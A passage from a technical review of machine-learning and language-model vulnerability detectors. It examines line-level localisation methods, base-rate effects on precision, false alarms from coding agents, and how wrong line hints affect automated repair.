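Later reruns vary even more. LineVul's top-1 accuracy was 40% in the reformatting experiment by Imgrund and colleagues, where random rankings scored 26% to 29%. Attention probably does better than chance on BigVul, but not by much. A new method's advantage over LineVul means little unless both were tested on the same functions, with missing labels handled the same way.

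Fu and Tantithamthavorn also measured how much code a developer would have to read across the whole test set. Starting with the functions most likely to be vulnerable, a developer using LineVul would find 20% of the vulnerable lines after reading 0.75% of the code, about 3,800 lines. Finding as many in random order would take about 20% of the code. Much of that reduction comes from knowing which functions to read. The vulnerable functions contain roughly a fifth of the test set's lines, so a perfect function-level detector with randomly ordered lines would reduce the reading to about 4% of the code.

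That function-level performance may depend on surface features. LineVul's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.42 when Fu and Tantithamthavorn replaced its tokeniser, which splits rare words into common pieces, with one that keeps words whole. They suspect that whole-word tokens represent unusual identifiers badly. The cause could instead be that the word-level tokeniser discards spaces and line breaks. LineVul later did much worse on reformatted code, which suggests that it relied on layout, but the tokeniser experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

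### Why top-10 accuracy can be good when DA is low

LineVul's top-10 accuracy of 0.65 looks much better than its Detection Alignment (DA), which was between 0.085 and 0.121 on BigVul. The two results are compatible because top-10 accuracy requires only one ground-truth line among the ten highest-ranked lines, while DA falls as more relevance goes to other lines.

Suppose that in the 30-line function, relevance falls in equal steps from 1 for the highest-ranked line to 0 for the lowest.

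| Ranks of the two flawed lines | Counts as a top-10 hit | DA |
|---|---|---|
| 6th and 15th | yes | 0.09 |
| 1st and 2nd | yes | 0.13 |

A mediocre ranking and a perfect one both count as hits and have a low DA, so LineVul's two scores don't establish how good its ranking is.

Researchers still use attention in this way. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to large language models in a system called LOVA.

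### Writing out the vulnerable line

An attention ranking doesn't tell the developer how many lines are vulnerable or when to stop reading. It also depends on the classifier, which may have learned spurious correlations. Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues (2026), in *LocVul*, therefore trained a second model to produce the vulnerable lines directly. The system works in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned CodeBERT classifies the function. Its F1 on BigVul is 0.91.
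2. If CodeBERT flags the function, a CodeT5 model with 223 million parameters reads it and writes out the lines it considers vulnerable. Its training examples are vulnerable functions paired with their ground-truth lines.
3. The generated text may differ slightly from the source. CodeT5 might write `copyString(buffer, input);` when the function contains `strcpy(buffer, input);`. The system compares the model's numerical representations of the lines and substitutes the most similar real one.
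4. The remaining lines follow in their original order, in case the developer wants to continue reading.

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues compared this with their own implementation of LineVul's attention ranking. Both methods used the same CodeBERT classifier and BigVul data, excluding vulnerable functions without usable line labels. The figures are averages over ten runs. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first ground-truth line, counted as 0 if that line is not in the top ten.

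| Measure | CodeT5 with matching | CodeT5 without matching | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | 82.8% | 80.6% | 71.4% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 79.4% | 76.9% | 43.6% |
| Ground-truth lines found in the top ten | 79.0% | 74.3% | 57.7% |
| Median initial false alarm | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Code read to find 20% of vulnerable lines | 0.57% | 0.70% | 0.61% |

The difference in top-10 accuracy understates the improvement. The mean reciprocal rank is 79.4% even though only 82.8% of functions have a hit, so at least 76% of functions must have a ground-truth line in first place. CodeT5 produced exactly the set of ground-truth lines in about 60% of the functions, which would almost never happen by chance.

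The two methods differ little in the last row, although CodeT5 ranks lines much better. Both use the same classifier, so the amount of code a developer must read probably depends more on the order of the functions than on the order of the lines within them.

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues argue that their line model doesn't inherit the spurious patterns of the function-level detector. It doesn't inherit the detector's own errors, but CodeT5 trains on the same dataset and can learn artefacts of its own, such as which kinds of lines BigVul's patches usually change. Because the ground truth comes from those patches, a model that learned this would score well even where the marked line isn't the flaw.

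Memorisation might also explain some of the success. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul's usual split have exact copies in the training data, and Kalouptsoglou and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. Exact copies alone could not produce a 60% rate of perfect answers, but near-copies and repeated fixes might contribute. Testing on projects outside the training data would help settle this, but Kalouptsoglou and colleagues tested only on BigVul.

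### Looking for lines that are hard to predict

*ANVIL* describes a system that needs no vulnerable functions for training. It assumes that vulnerable code is rare, so a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary code will tend to predict something else in its place. The system hides one line at a time, uses the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama to fill the gap from the surrounding code, and compares the generated line with the real one.

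The surrounding code is normally the whole function, or a smaller block within it if the function is longer than 500 lines. Each line's anomaly score is the sum of four rescaled parts:

- the model's average loss on the real line, which is high when the model considers its tokens unlikely
- whether the generated line differs from the real one in any way
- how evenly the model spreads its probability over the ten likeliest first tokens, with the highest scores for intermediate cases
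- the number of syntactic elements in the real line, since complex lines give more room for mistakes

The second part catches small differences. If the code contains `if (a >= 0)` and the model predicts `if (a > 0)`, the average loss may be low because only one character differs, even though that character can determine whether a program reads outside an array.

However, an unusual line is not necessarily vulnerable, and a mistake that many programmers make may be easy to predict. The fourth part of the score doesn't use the language model. On Magma, a collection of 138 confirmed vulnerabilities, this part alone had a ROC-AUC of 55.6%, compared with 66.3% for the full score. The researchers also used Magma to set the constants in the formula, so the system did need some labelled data.

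The detector was then tested on 273 vulnerable PrimeVul functions from projects in neither BigVul nor Devign. The ROC-AUC figures also cover lines from 9,273 safe functions. LLMAO is another line-level detector based on a large language model.

| Method | Training labels | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANVIL | none | 11.7% | 31.3% | 41.4% | 61.8% |
| LLMAO | BigVul | 9.2% | 17.3% | 26.2% | 51.8% |
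| LineVD | BigVul | 9.2% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 49.6% |
| LineVul | BigVul | 4.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 49.6% |

LineVul had an easier task than the other models because it ranked only the lines within its token limit, about 25 per function instead of 141. About 6.7% of those lines were vulnerable, so a random ranking would put a vulnerable line first roughly that often. LineVul did so 4.0% of the time. Whatever it had learned about lines in BigVul didn't carry over to new projects.

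ANVIL's lead in top-1 accuracy is about 32 functions against 25, which could be luck, but its lead in top-5 accuracy is much clearer. Random guessing would get about 2% for top-1 and 10% for top-5 in a 141-line function with three vulnerable lines, but the average over real functions will be higher because some are short.

The fixed versions of these functions may have been in CodeLlama's training data, so the model could have reproduced them from memory. To check, the researchers tested ANVIL on 147 vulnerable functions whose flaws became public after the model's training ended. Top-5 accuracy was 47.3% and ROC-AUC was 68.6%, slightly better than before. These functions were shorter, which makes a high top-5 accuracy easier to reach, but the results give no sign that ANVIL depended on memorised fixes.

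As a stand-alone detector, ANVIL would still produce far too many false alarms. At the threshold with the best F1, 0.62% of the lines it flagged were vulnerable. On a balanced sample of lines, its F1 was 0.676, while LineVul and LineVD scored 0.667 by flagging every line.

The researchers acknowledge the problem and use the scores to help fuzzers instead. They kept only the starting inputs that reached at least one of the 10% most anomalous lines, which removed 34% of the inputs. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzers then triggered an average of 39.6 bugs instead of 36.2. The comparison doesn't include a randomly reduced set of inputs, so some of the gain could come from having fewer inputs. With ANVIL's help, a fuzzer also found two unknown memory errors in SFML, a multimedia library. Here a crash confirms the flaw, so the result doesn't depend on labels.

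### X-LocVul: good localisation, poor detection

In the Detection Alignment experiment, LineVul and CodeT5 had high F1 scores but low agreement with the ground-truth lines. Le and Huynh report nearly the opposite for X-LocVul. In their three-stage system, UniXcoder detects vulnerable functions, CodeT5 writes a suspected line that the system matches to the source, and a small Qwen model explains the flaw.

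| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked line is a ground-truth line | 83.79% |
| Vulnerable functions that the detector flags | 4.69% |
| Safe functions that the detector flags | 0.11% |
| Accuracy on vulnerable and patched versions | 49.7% to 50.3% |
| Vulnerable functions flagged in later code | 0% |

CodeT5 can identify the vulnerable line accurately even if UniXcoder relies on the wrong code to classify the function, because the two models are separate. CodeT5 has learned which line to identify when given a vulnerable function. It doesn't explain UniXcoder's decisions, so its accuracy is no evidence that UniXcoder uses the right code.

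UniXcoder also did worse by some measures than a much simpler logistic classifier based on the words in a function. The logistic classifier had an F1 of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for UniXcoder. It found 53% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 17% of the safe ones.

Le and Huynh trained UniXcoder to predict the type of weakness as well, hoping this would improve detection. To test this, they shuffled the type labels so that they no longer matched the functions. F1 was 0.082 with shuffled labels and 0.077 with correct ones, so any benefit from the extra task didn't depend on whether the labels were correct.

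### A threshold that stopped working on later code

Despite the zero in the last row, the detector could still separate vulnerable from safe functions to some extent. Its ROC-AUC on the later code was 0.782, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a detector in use needs a threshold. Suppose vulnerable functions typically scored 0.7 and safe ones 0.2 on the validation data, and the experimenters set the threshold at 0.5. If those scores fall to 0.4 and 0.1 on later code, the order is still right but the detector flags nothing. Le and Huynh kept the threshold from the validation data, and the detector missed every vulnerable function in all five training runs.

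The same thing happened on BigVul projects that were not in the training data, where the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 but found only 0.2% of the vulnerable functions.

Choosing a new threshold on recent labelled code would probably restore some recall, but many alerts would be false. On the later code, precision averaged over the possible levels of recall was only about 0.11, compared with about 0.03 for random scores. Le and Huynh don't report results with a new threshold because they had no separate recent data for choosing one, and choosing it on the test data would overstate the detector's performance.

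### Localisation scores and the whole pipeline

For a user, the system succeeds only if it both flags the vulnerable function and names the right line:

share flagged and located = share flagged × share located among those flagged

If the 83.79% also held for the functions that X-LocVul flags, the system would find and locate 0.0469 × 0.8379, or about 4%, of the vulnerabilities. Even a perfect line model could not raise this above 4.69%, and the result on the later code would be zero. Le and Huynh do not report an overall figure because their experiments used different datasets.

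Scoring localisation only on vulnerable functions also hides what happens after a false alarm. A safe function has no vulnerable line, so it can't be included in the score. But a model trained to always mark a line as vulnerable will normally mark one in a safe function too, giving the developer a precise location for a flaw that doesn't exist.

Le and Huynh also measured how much time the first stage saves by filtering out safe functions before they reach the slower models. In a test with 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, it removed 95 safe ones and passed on the other 105, which reduced the average processing time by 47%. Those 105 must include all 100 vulnerable functions, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 4.69%.

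A model with the correct line can still explain the vulnerability poorly. Two people rated the Qwen model's explanations of 50 vulnerable functions. When the model also received the predicted line, the average score for supporting evidence rose from 2.27 to 3.42 out of 5, but the score for identifying the root cause stayed at about 1.4. Even with the correct line and the correct type of weakness, 87% of the explanations contained an unsupported claim.

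Le and Huynh say they no longer have the list of test functions, the detector's individual predictions or the line rankings, so most of these results can't be checked. Only the ratings of the explanations can be recalculated from the published data. The missing rankings matter because the localisation figures are hard to reconcile. More than 90% of the generated statements matched no source line exactly, yet a version that accepted only exact matches still had a top-1 accuracy of 41.6%.

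## Security tools in use: false alarms, wrong locations and repairs

Most of the test sets discussed so far contained a much larger share of vulnerable functions than a real project does. A team scanning its own code also has no labels to check the alerts against, and someone has to fix the vulnerabilities that turn out to be real.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and 1% of them are vulnerable. The team scans it with a detector that has a recall of 84.37% and a false-positive rate of 22.78%, the rates of Qwen3-8B when Huang and colleagues tested it on vulnerable and unrelated functions. Then

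true alerts = 100 × 0.8437 ≈ 84

false alerts = 9,900 × 0.2278 ≈ 2,255

precision = 84 / (84 + 2,255) ≈ 3.6%

F1 = 2 × 84 / (2 × 84 + 2,255 + 16) ≈ 0.07

The same two rates gave an F1 of 0.84 in the original test, because about 57% of the functions there were vulnerable. In the project, the team would have to check about 28 alerts for each real flaw.

| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Precision | F1 | False alerts per true alert |
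|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 83% | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 29% | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.07 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.007 | 270 |

If 1% of the scanned code is vulnerable, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 22.78% to about 0.85% for half of the alerts to be correct. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a project contains.

### LineVul on complete code bases

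In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024), Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues ran LineVul and three other detectors on complete code bases. They built their dataset, Real-Vul, from the ten projects with the largest number of vulnerable functions in BigVul, including Chromium, Linux and FFmpeg, and added all the other functions from a snapshot of each project. They call these added functions "uncertain" because some may have unreported flaws.

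| LineVul tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul functions held back from training | 96% | 84% | 0.90 |
| Real-Vul | 1% | 90% | 0.02 |

Even the 90% recall is probably an overestimate. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul, so LineVul was probably trained on most of them.

LineVul's precision fell partly because vulnerable functions are rare in Real-Vul's test set, making up 1,110 of about 914,000 functions, or 0.12%. LineVul's BigVul scores imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. If its detection and false-positive rates had stayed the same on Real-Vul, its precision would have been about one third. It was only 1%, so LineVul must also have flagged a much larger share of the safe functions than it did on BigVul.

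The paper's figures for LineVul's false-positive rate are inconsistent. LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms, which is 13% of the 913,249 uncertain functions in the test set. But the paper's list of projects adds up to only about 271,000 functions, including the training data. Its analysis of project size also gives false-positive rates of 79% to 87% for Chromium and Linux. The reported accuracy of 89% fits the lower rate, while the reported ROC-AUC of 0.58 fits the higher one. Precision is about 1% in both cases.

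Chakraborty and colleagues blame overfitting to particular tokens. They used the attribution method LIME to list the tokens that pushed LineVul towards a "vulnerable" prediction, then compared how common these tokens were in its true and false positives. The difference was not significant (p = 0.13). A detector that reacts to the same tokens whether or not there is a flaw would produce this result, but so would many others. Dependence on BigVul's layout is another possible cause, given how badly LineVul did on reformatted code.

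Training LineVul on Real-Vul itself, with equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, raised its precision to 11%, with a recall of 99%. Adding copies of the training functions with dead code inserted lowered recall to 65% but raised precision to 37%, which means almost two out of three alerts would still be false.

### Coding agents and other language-model tools

LineVul reads one function at a time, whereas an agent can search the project for callers and definitions. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with specialised research tools and traditional analysers such as CodeQL, which searches code using hand-written queries.

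The researchers first measured recall on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java. They then ran the tools on 24 actively maintained projects or parts of projects and estimated the share of false warnings. The table shows five of the eleven tools. RepoAudit covers only C and C++, and IRIS only Java, so their recall is based on 110 and 105 of the known flaws, respectively.

| Tool | Known flaws found | Warnings on the 24 projects | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java |
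|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 62% | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 72% | 131 | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 2% | 453 | 95% | – |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 31% | 268 | – | 79% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 6,874 | 86% | 77% |

Codex's 44 warnings included 35 real flaws, while Claude Code's 131 included 28. Dividing each tool's total usage cost by the number of real flaws it found gives about $3.70 per flaw for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code, excluding the cost of checking the warnings.

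The researchers also used Codex to decide which warnings were real, so it may have repeated its mistakes when judging its own warnings. However, human reviewers checked up to five warnings labeled real and five labeled false for each tool and project. Codex never had more than five of either kind in a project, so the reviewers probably checked all 44 of its warnings. Across all the tools, they agreed with 94% of the labels they checked.

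Recall may be lower on new flaws than on the known ones. The known flaws were already public, so the models' training data could have included some of them, and the agents were told which type of weakness to look for. On the live projects, nobody knows how many flaws the tools missed.

Li and colleagues attribute Codex's lower error rate to more careful checking, because it made 32 tool calls per warning, against 21 for Claude Code. But Claude Code made almost twice as many calls in total (2,702 against 1,415), and its ratio is lower because it reported three times as many warnings. The two tools also differ in both model and agent software, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

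The researchers sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. In 3,734 of them (63%), the tool had treated a harmless operation as dangerous. In another 15%, it had not followed the code into other functions or files, and in 9% it had overlooked a check or a clean-up step. The 63% is a poor guide to other tools, because IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734 cases. For Claude Code, the share was 42%. When a false alarm had several causes, the sorting rules also gave priority to the harmless-operation category.

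One false alarm appears to come from a spurious correlation. A language model treated a variable named `new` as freshly allocated memory and warned that it might be null. Renaming the variable and running the tool again would show whether the name caused the false alarm, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

Another false alarm came from missing context. Claude Code reported that a Linux function returned early without releasing some memory, but the function's caller releases that memory whenever the call fails. A detector working from a function-level dataset would not have had the caller's code, but Claude Code had access to it and still got this wrong.

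The tools also missed flaws because they lacked information about individual projects. Many projects have their own routines for reserving and releasing memory. When the researchers gave the tools a list of these routines, the share of memory leaks they found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL.

### Right file, wrong line

A correct alert can still give the wrong location. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 on ten small C# projects containing 63 flaws. The models always identified the right file but never the right position within it.

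The researchers therefore ignored location errors when scoring the language models but counted them for three static analysers. The language models had average F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for the analysers. If the researchers had required the right location from every tool, the language models would have scored zero. Naming the right file was also fairly easy, since the files averaged about 740 characters, or perhaps 20 to 30 lines.

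When a model reports the wrong line number, it may have found the real flaw or mistaken harmless code for one. Suppose line 27 puts unchecked user input into a database query, but the model's report gives line 31. If the report describes that input and that query, the model has probably found the flaw and miscounted the lines. If it instead describes a harmless statement on line 31 as the flaw, the explanation is wrong too, and correcting the line number would not help.

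Gnieciak and Szandala suspect that the location errors come from tokenisation, since tokens don't correspond to lines and columns. They did not test this. One could number every line, or have the model copy out the flawed line, and see whether the errors disappear. Their scoring gives some support to miscounting as the cause, because they accepted a finding only if it matched a real flaw in every respect except its position.

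Language models sometimes get the position right. In the recall test by Li and colleagues, a warning counted only if it identified the vulnerable point in the code, and the two agents found 62% and 72% of the flaws. Codex and Claude Code search files with standard commands that can print line numbers, so they don't have to count lines themselves.

### What a wrong line costs in repairs

In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of line affects automated repair. They tested three language models on 230 real vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, giving them the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw and, in some runs, a line to look at. A repair counted only if it passed both a security test that the vulnerable version fails and ordinary tests of the program's functionality.

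| Line given to the model | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| The lines that the official patch changed | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
| A random line within five lines of them | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| A random line more than five lines away | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

Precise line numbers raised the average by 8 repairs, and distant ones lowered it by 3.6. All three models changed in the same direction in both cases. But each model had only one attempt per flaw, so the smaller differences, such as DeepSeek-R1's fall from 44 to 43, could be chance. Line numbers that were off by a few lines helped about as little as giving no line number.

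The experiment could understate the harm from a wrong line. The models also received the public description of the flaw and an example of a similar repair. Without them, the models repaired far fewer vulnerabilities (GPT-4.1, for instance, repaired 22 instead of 43). A developer with a new alert has no such description and may rely more on the highlighted line.

The benefit of knowing the precise lines may be overestimated, because they are the lines that developers chose to change and so reveal something about the fix as well as the flaw.

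Even when given precise lines, the models repaired on average fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities. Test results helped much more. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told why its patch had failed and could try again, for up to five rounds, it repaired 122 vulnerabilities instead of 52. Some of these patches may pass the tests without fully removing the flaw, a risk that Wei and colleagues acknowledge for all their results.

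### UntrustVul: checking the highlighted lines

If wrong lines mislead people, a program could try to identify them before a developer sees the alert. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step filter that takes an alert and its line scores as input.

First, three small code models vote on whether each highlighted line resembles lines from past vulnerabilities. The researchers trained them on 2,706 BigVul functions, after removing changes that seemed unrelated to the flaws. Second, the filter checks whether a harmless-looking line can influence a risky-looking one through the program's control flow or data. If it can't, the filter treats the line as irrelevant.

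The filter then calculates a trust score:

T = Σᵢ (sᵢ + nᵢ) / (1 + dᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the detector's attention on line i, dᵢ is the number of steps from line i to the nearest risky-looking line, and nᵢ is the share of attention on that risky-looking line. If line i is itself risky-looking, dᵢ and nᵢ are 0. Lines with no connection to a risky-looking line add nothing.

Tung and colleagues illustrate this with a function that writes diagnostic data to a file. The flaw is on line 7, which opens the file without checking that its name leads where it should. LineVul flagged the function with almost 100% confidence, but gave line 7 only 8% of its attention. Lines 4, 5 and 8 received 64% together, although none of them can affect line 7. Line 3, with 6%, decides whether line 7 runs. The score is therefore

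T = (0.06 + 0.08) / 2 + 0.08 = 0.15

which is low, so the filter marks the alert as untrustworthy.

The researchers tested the filter on about 115,000 correct alerts from four detectors, including LineVul. For each alert, they divided the number of lines that were both highlighted and in the ground truth by the number that were in at least one of the two sets. They called the alert untrustworthy if the result was at most 0.5. By this standard, 64% to 93% of the alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The standard is strict. For example, if the patch changed one line and the detector highlighted that line and two others, the ratio is 1/3 and the alert fails.

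The detector's confidence did not help find these alerts, since its correlation with the overlap was between −0.19 and 0.11. UntrustVul did better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.72 to 0.88. Its F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.91 are less impressive because most alerts were untrustworthy. On LineVul's BigVul alerts, its F1 was 0.86, while marking every alert as untrustworthy would give 0.90.

An "untrustworthy" alert in this test is still correct, because the function really is vulnerable. Tung and colleagues suggest that developers could spend less effort on such alerts or even discard them, but discarding them would lose most of the flaws that the detectors found. Keeping the alert and hiding the highlighted lines would be safer.

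The test also left out false alarms, although they would make up 96% of the alerts in the 10,000-function project. A false alarm that highlights a risky-looking but safe line would pass the filter. UntrustVul can warn a developer about a bad explanation, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces false alarms.

### Confirming a flaw by running the program

Running the program provides evidence that doesn't depend on line scores or labels. *From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents T2L-Agent, which starts from a crash and looks for the lines that caused it. The paper's 50 test cases are known flaws in C and C++ projects, each with an input that triggers the crash.

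The agent runs the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports forbidden memory accesses. It passes the crash report and the chain of function calls to a language model, which lists suspicious lines. The model then reads the code around those lines and revises the list.

In its best runs, T2L-Agent identified the right section of code for 58.0% of the flaws (with GPT-5) and 54.8% of the flawed lines (with Qwen3 Next 80B). Without the evidence from running the program, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0% on both measures. T2L-Agent's design evidently depends on having a crash to start from. Language models can still find flaws by reading code, as Codex and Claude Code did for most of the known flaws in the project-scale study.

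The 54.8% may overstate how well the agent would perform in real use. It is the share of flawed lines that appear anywhere in the agent's list, with no penalty for wrong suggestions. The largest gains came from a step that adds more suggestions. In the paper's case study, the agent also compared its suggestions with the correct answer between rounds. If those comparisons influenced what it did next, a user looking for an unknown flaw could not expect the same results.

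Reproducing a crash removes much of the doubt about a warning that may rest on spurious evidence. A detector may flag code because of a suspicious variable name or an unusual layout, but neither can make a program write outside its memory. If an input causes such a write, the fault is real even if the detector flagged the code for a bad reason.

A crash may occur only in a test program that calls the function in a way the real software never does, or it may have no security consequences. It also shows where the program failed, which may not be where the mistake is, as in Git's `path_name()`.

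Failing to reproduce a crash is much weaker evidence. For PatchEval, Wei and colleagues tried to build working security tests for 1,000 publicly known vulnerabilities, allowing two hours for each, and succeeded with 230. All 1,000 had an official patch and a public description, so the other 770 were almost certainly not all false alarms. Many flaws also never cause a crash, such as a missing permission check that lets users read each other's files.

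If an agent investigated every alert in the 10,000-function project, reproduced 40% of the real flaws among them and never confirmed a false alarm, it would report 34 flaws. Precision would rise from 3.6% to 100% and F1 from 0.07 to about 0.50. But 66 flaws would remain, 50 that the agent could not reproduce and 16 that the detector never flagged. The team would see only the 34 confirmed flaws and could not tell from them whether the project had 100 flaws or 1,000.

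Confirming findings also doesn't stop misleading code from misdirecting the search. In the refactoring experiment by Zhu and colleagues, every success required a real crash, yet GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded much less often after harmless changes to the code.

### Triage and diagnosis

A detector that relies on shortcuts could still be useful for triage (deciding what to check first). In the 10,000-function project, the team would read 2,340 flagged functions and find 84 of the 100 flaws, compared with about 23 if it read the same number at random. The reason behind an alert doesn't matter for triage as long as the shortcut works in the project the team is scanning.

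A detector that relies on a shortcut can still help a reader choose which code to check, depending on the shortcut. Calls to risky routines may accompany flaws in many projects, but the layout of BigVul's vulnerable functions will not. Real-Vul gives conflicting figures for LineVul's false-positive rate. At 13%, LineVul's alerts would have led a reader to 90% of the known flaws in about an eighth of the code. At around 80%, the reader would have had to check about four fifths of the code, hardly better than reading at random. A team can also lose the benefit by keeping an old decision threshold, as X-LocVul's zero recall on later code showed.

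A fair test of a triage tool would compare it with a simple rule, such as reading the longest functions first. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a comparison.

A tool used for diagnosis has to identify the mistake and give a correct reason, because a developer may change the code based on its output. The PatchEval results suggest that reporting the wrong line can be worse than reporting no line. A detector that has only learned which functions tend to be vulnerable should therefore flag just the function, and a person or an agent that can run the program should diagnose the mistake.

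Gnieciak and Szandala instead recommend using language models for early triage and rule-based analysers for verification. In their own results, however, SonarQube and CodeQL had average recalls of only 19% and 28%, so a team that kept only the findings these tools confirmed would miss most of the real flaws. An alert from a precise analyser can support a finding, but the lack of an alert is little evidence that the finding is wrong.

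A detector that relies on a shortcut can also miss a whole kind of flaw. The 16 missed flaws in the example may, for instance, all lack the calls that the detector has learned to associate with vulnerability. The team would then never review flaws of that kind, however often it repeated the scan. Reading a random sample of the functions that the detector cleared would eventually uncover these flaws. But only 16 of the 7,660 cleared functions are flawed, so the team would have to read nearly 500 on average to find one.
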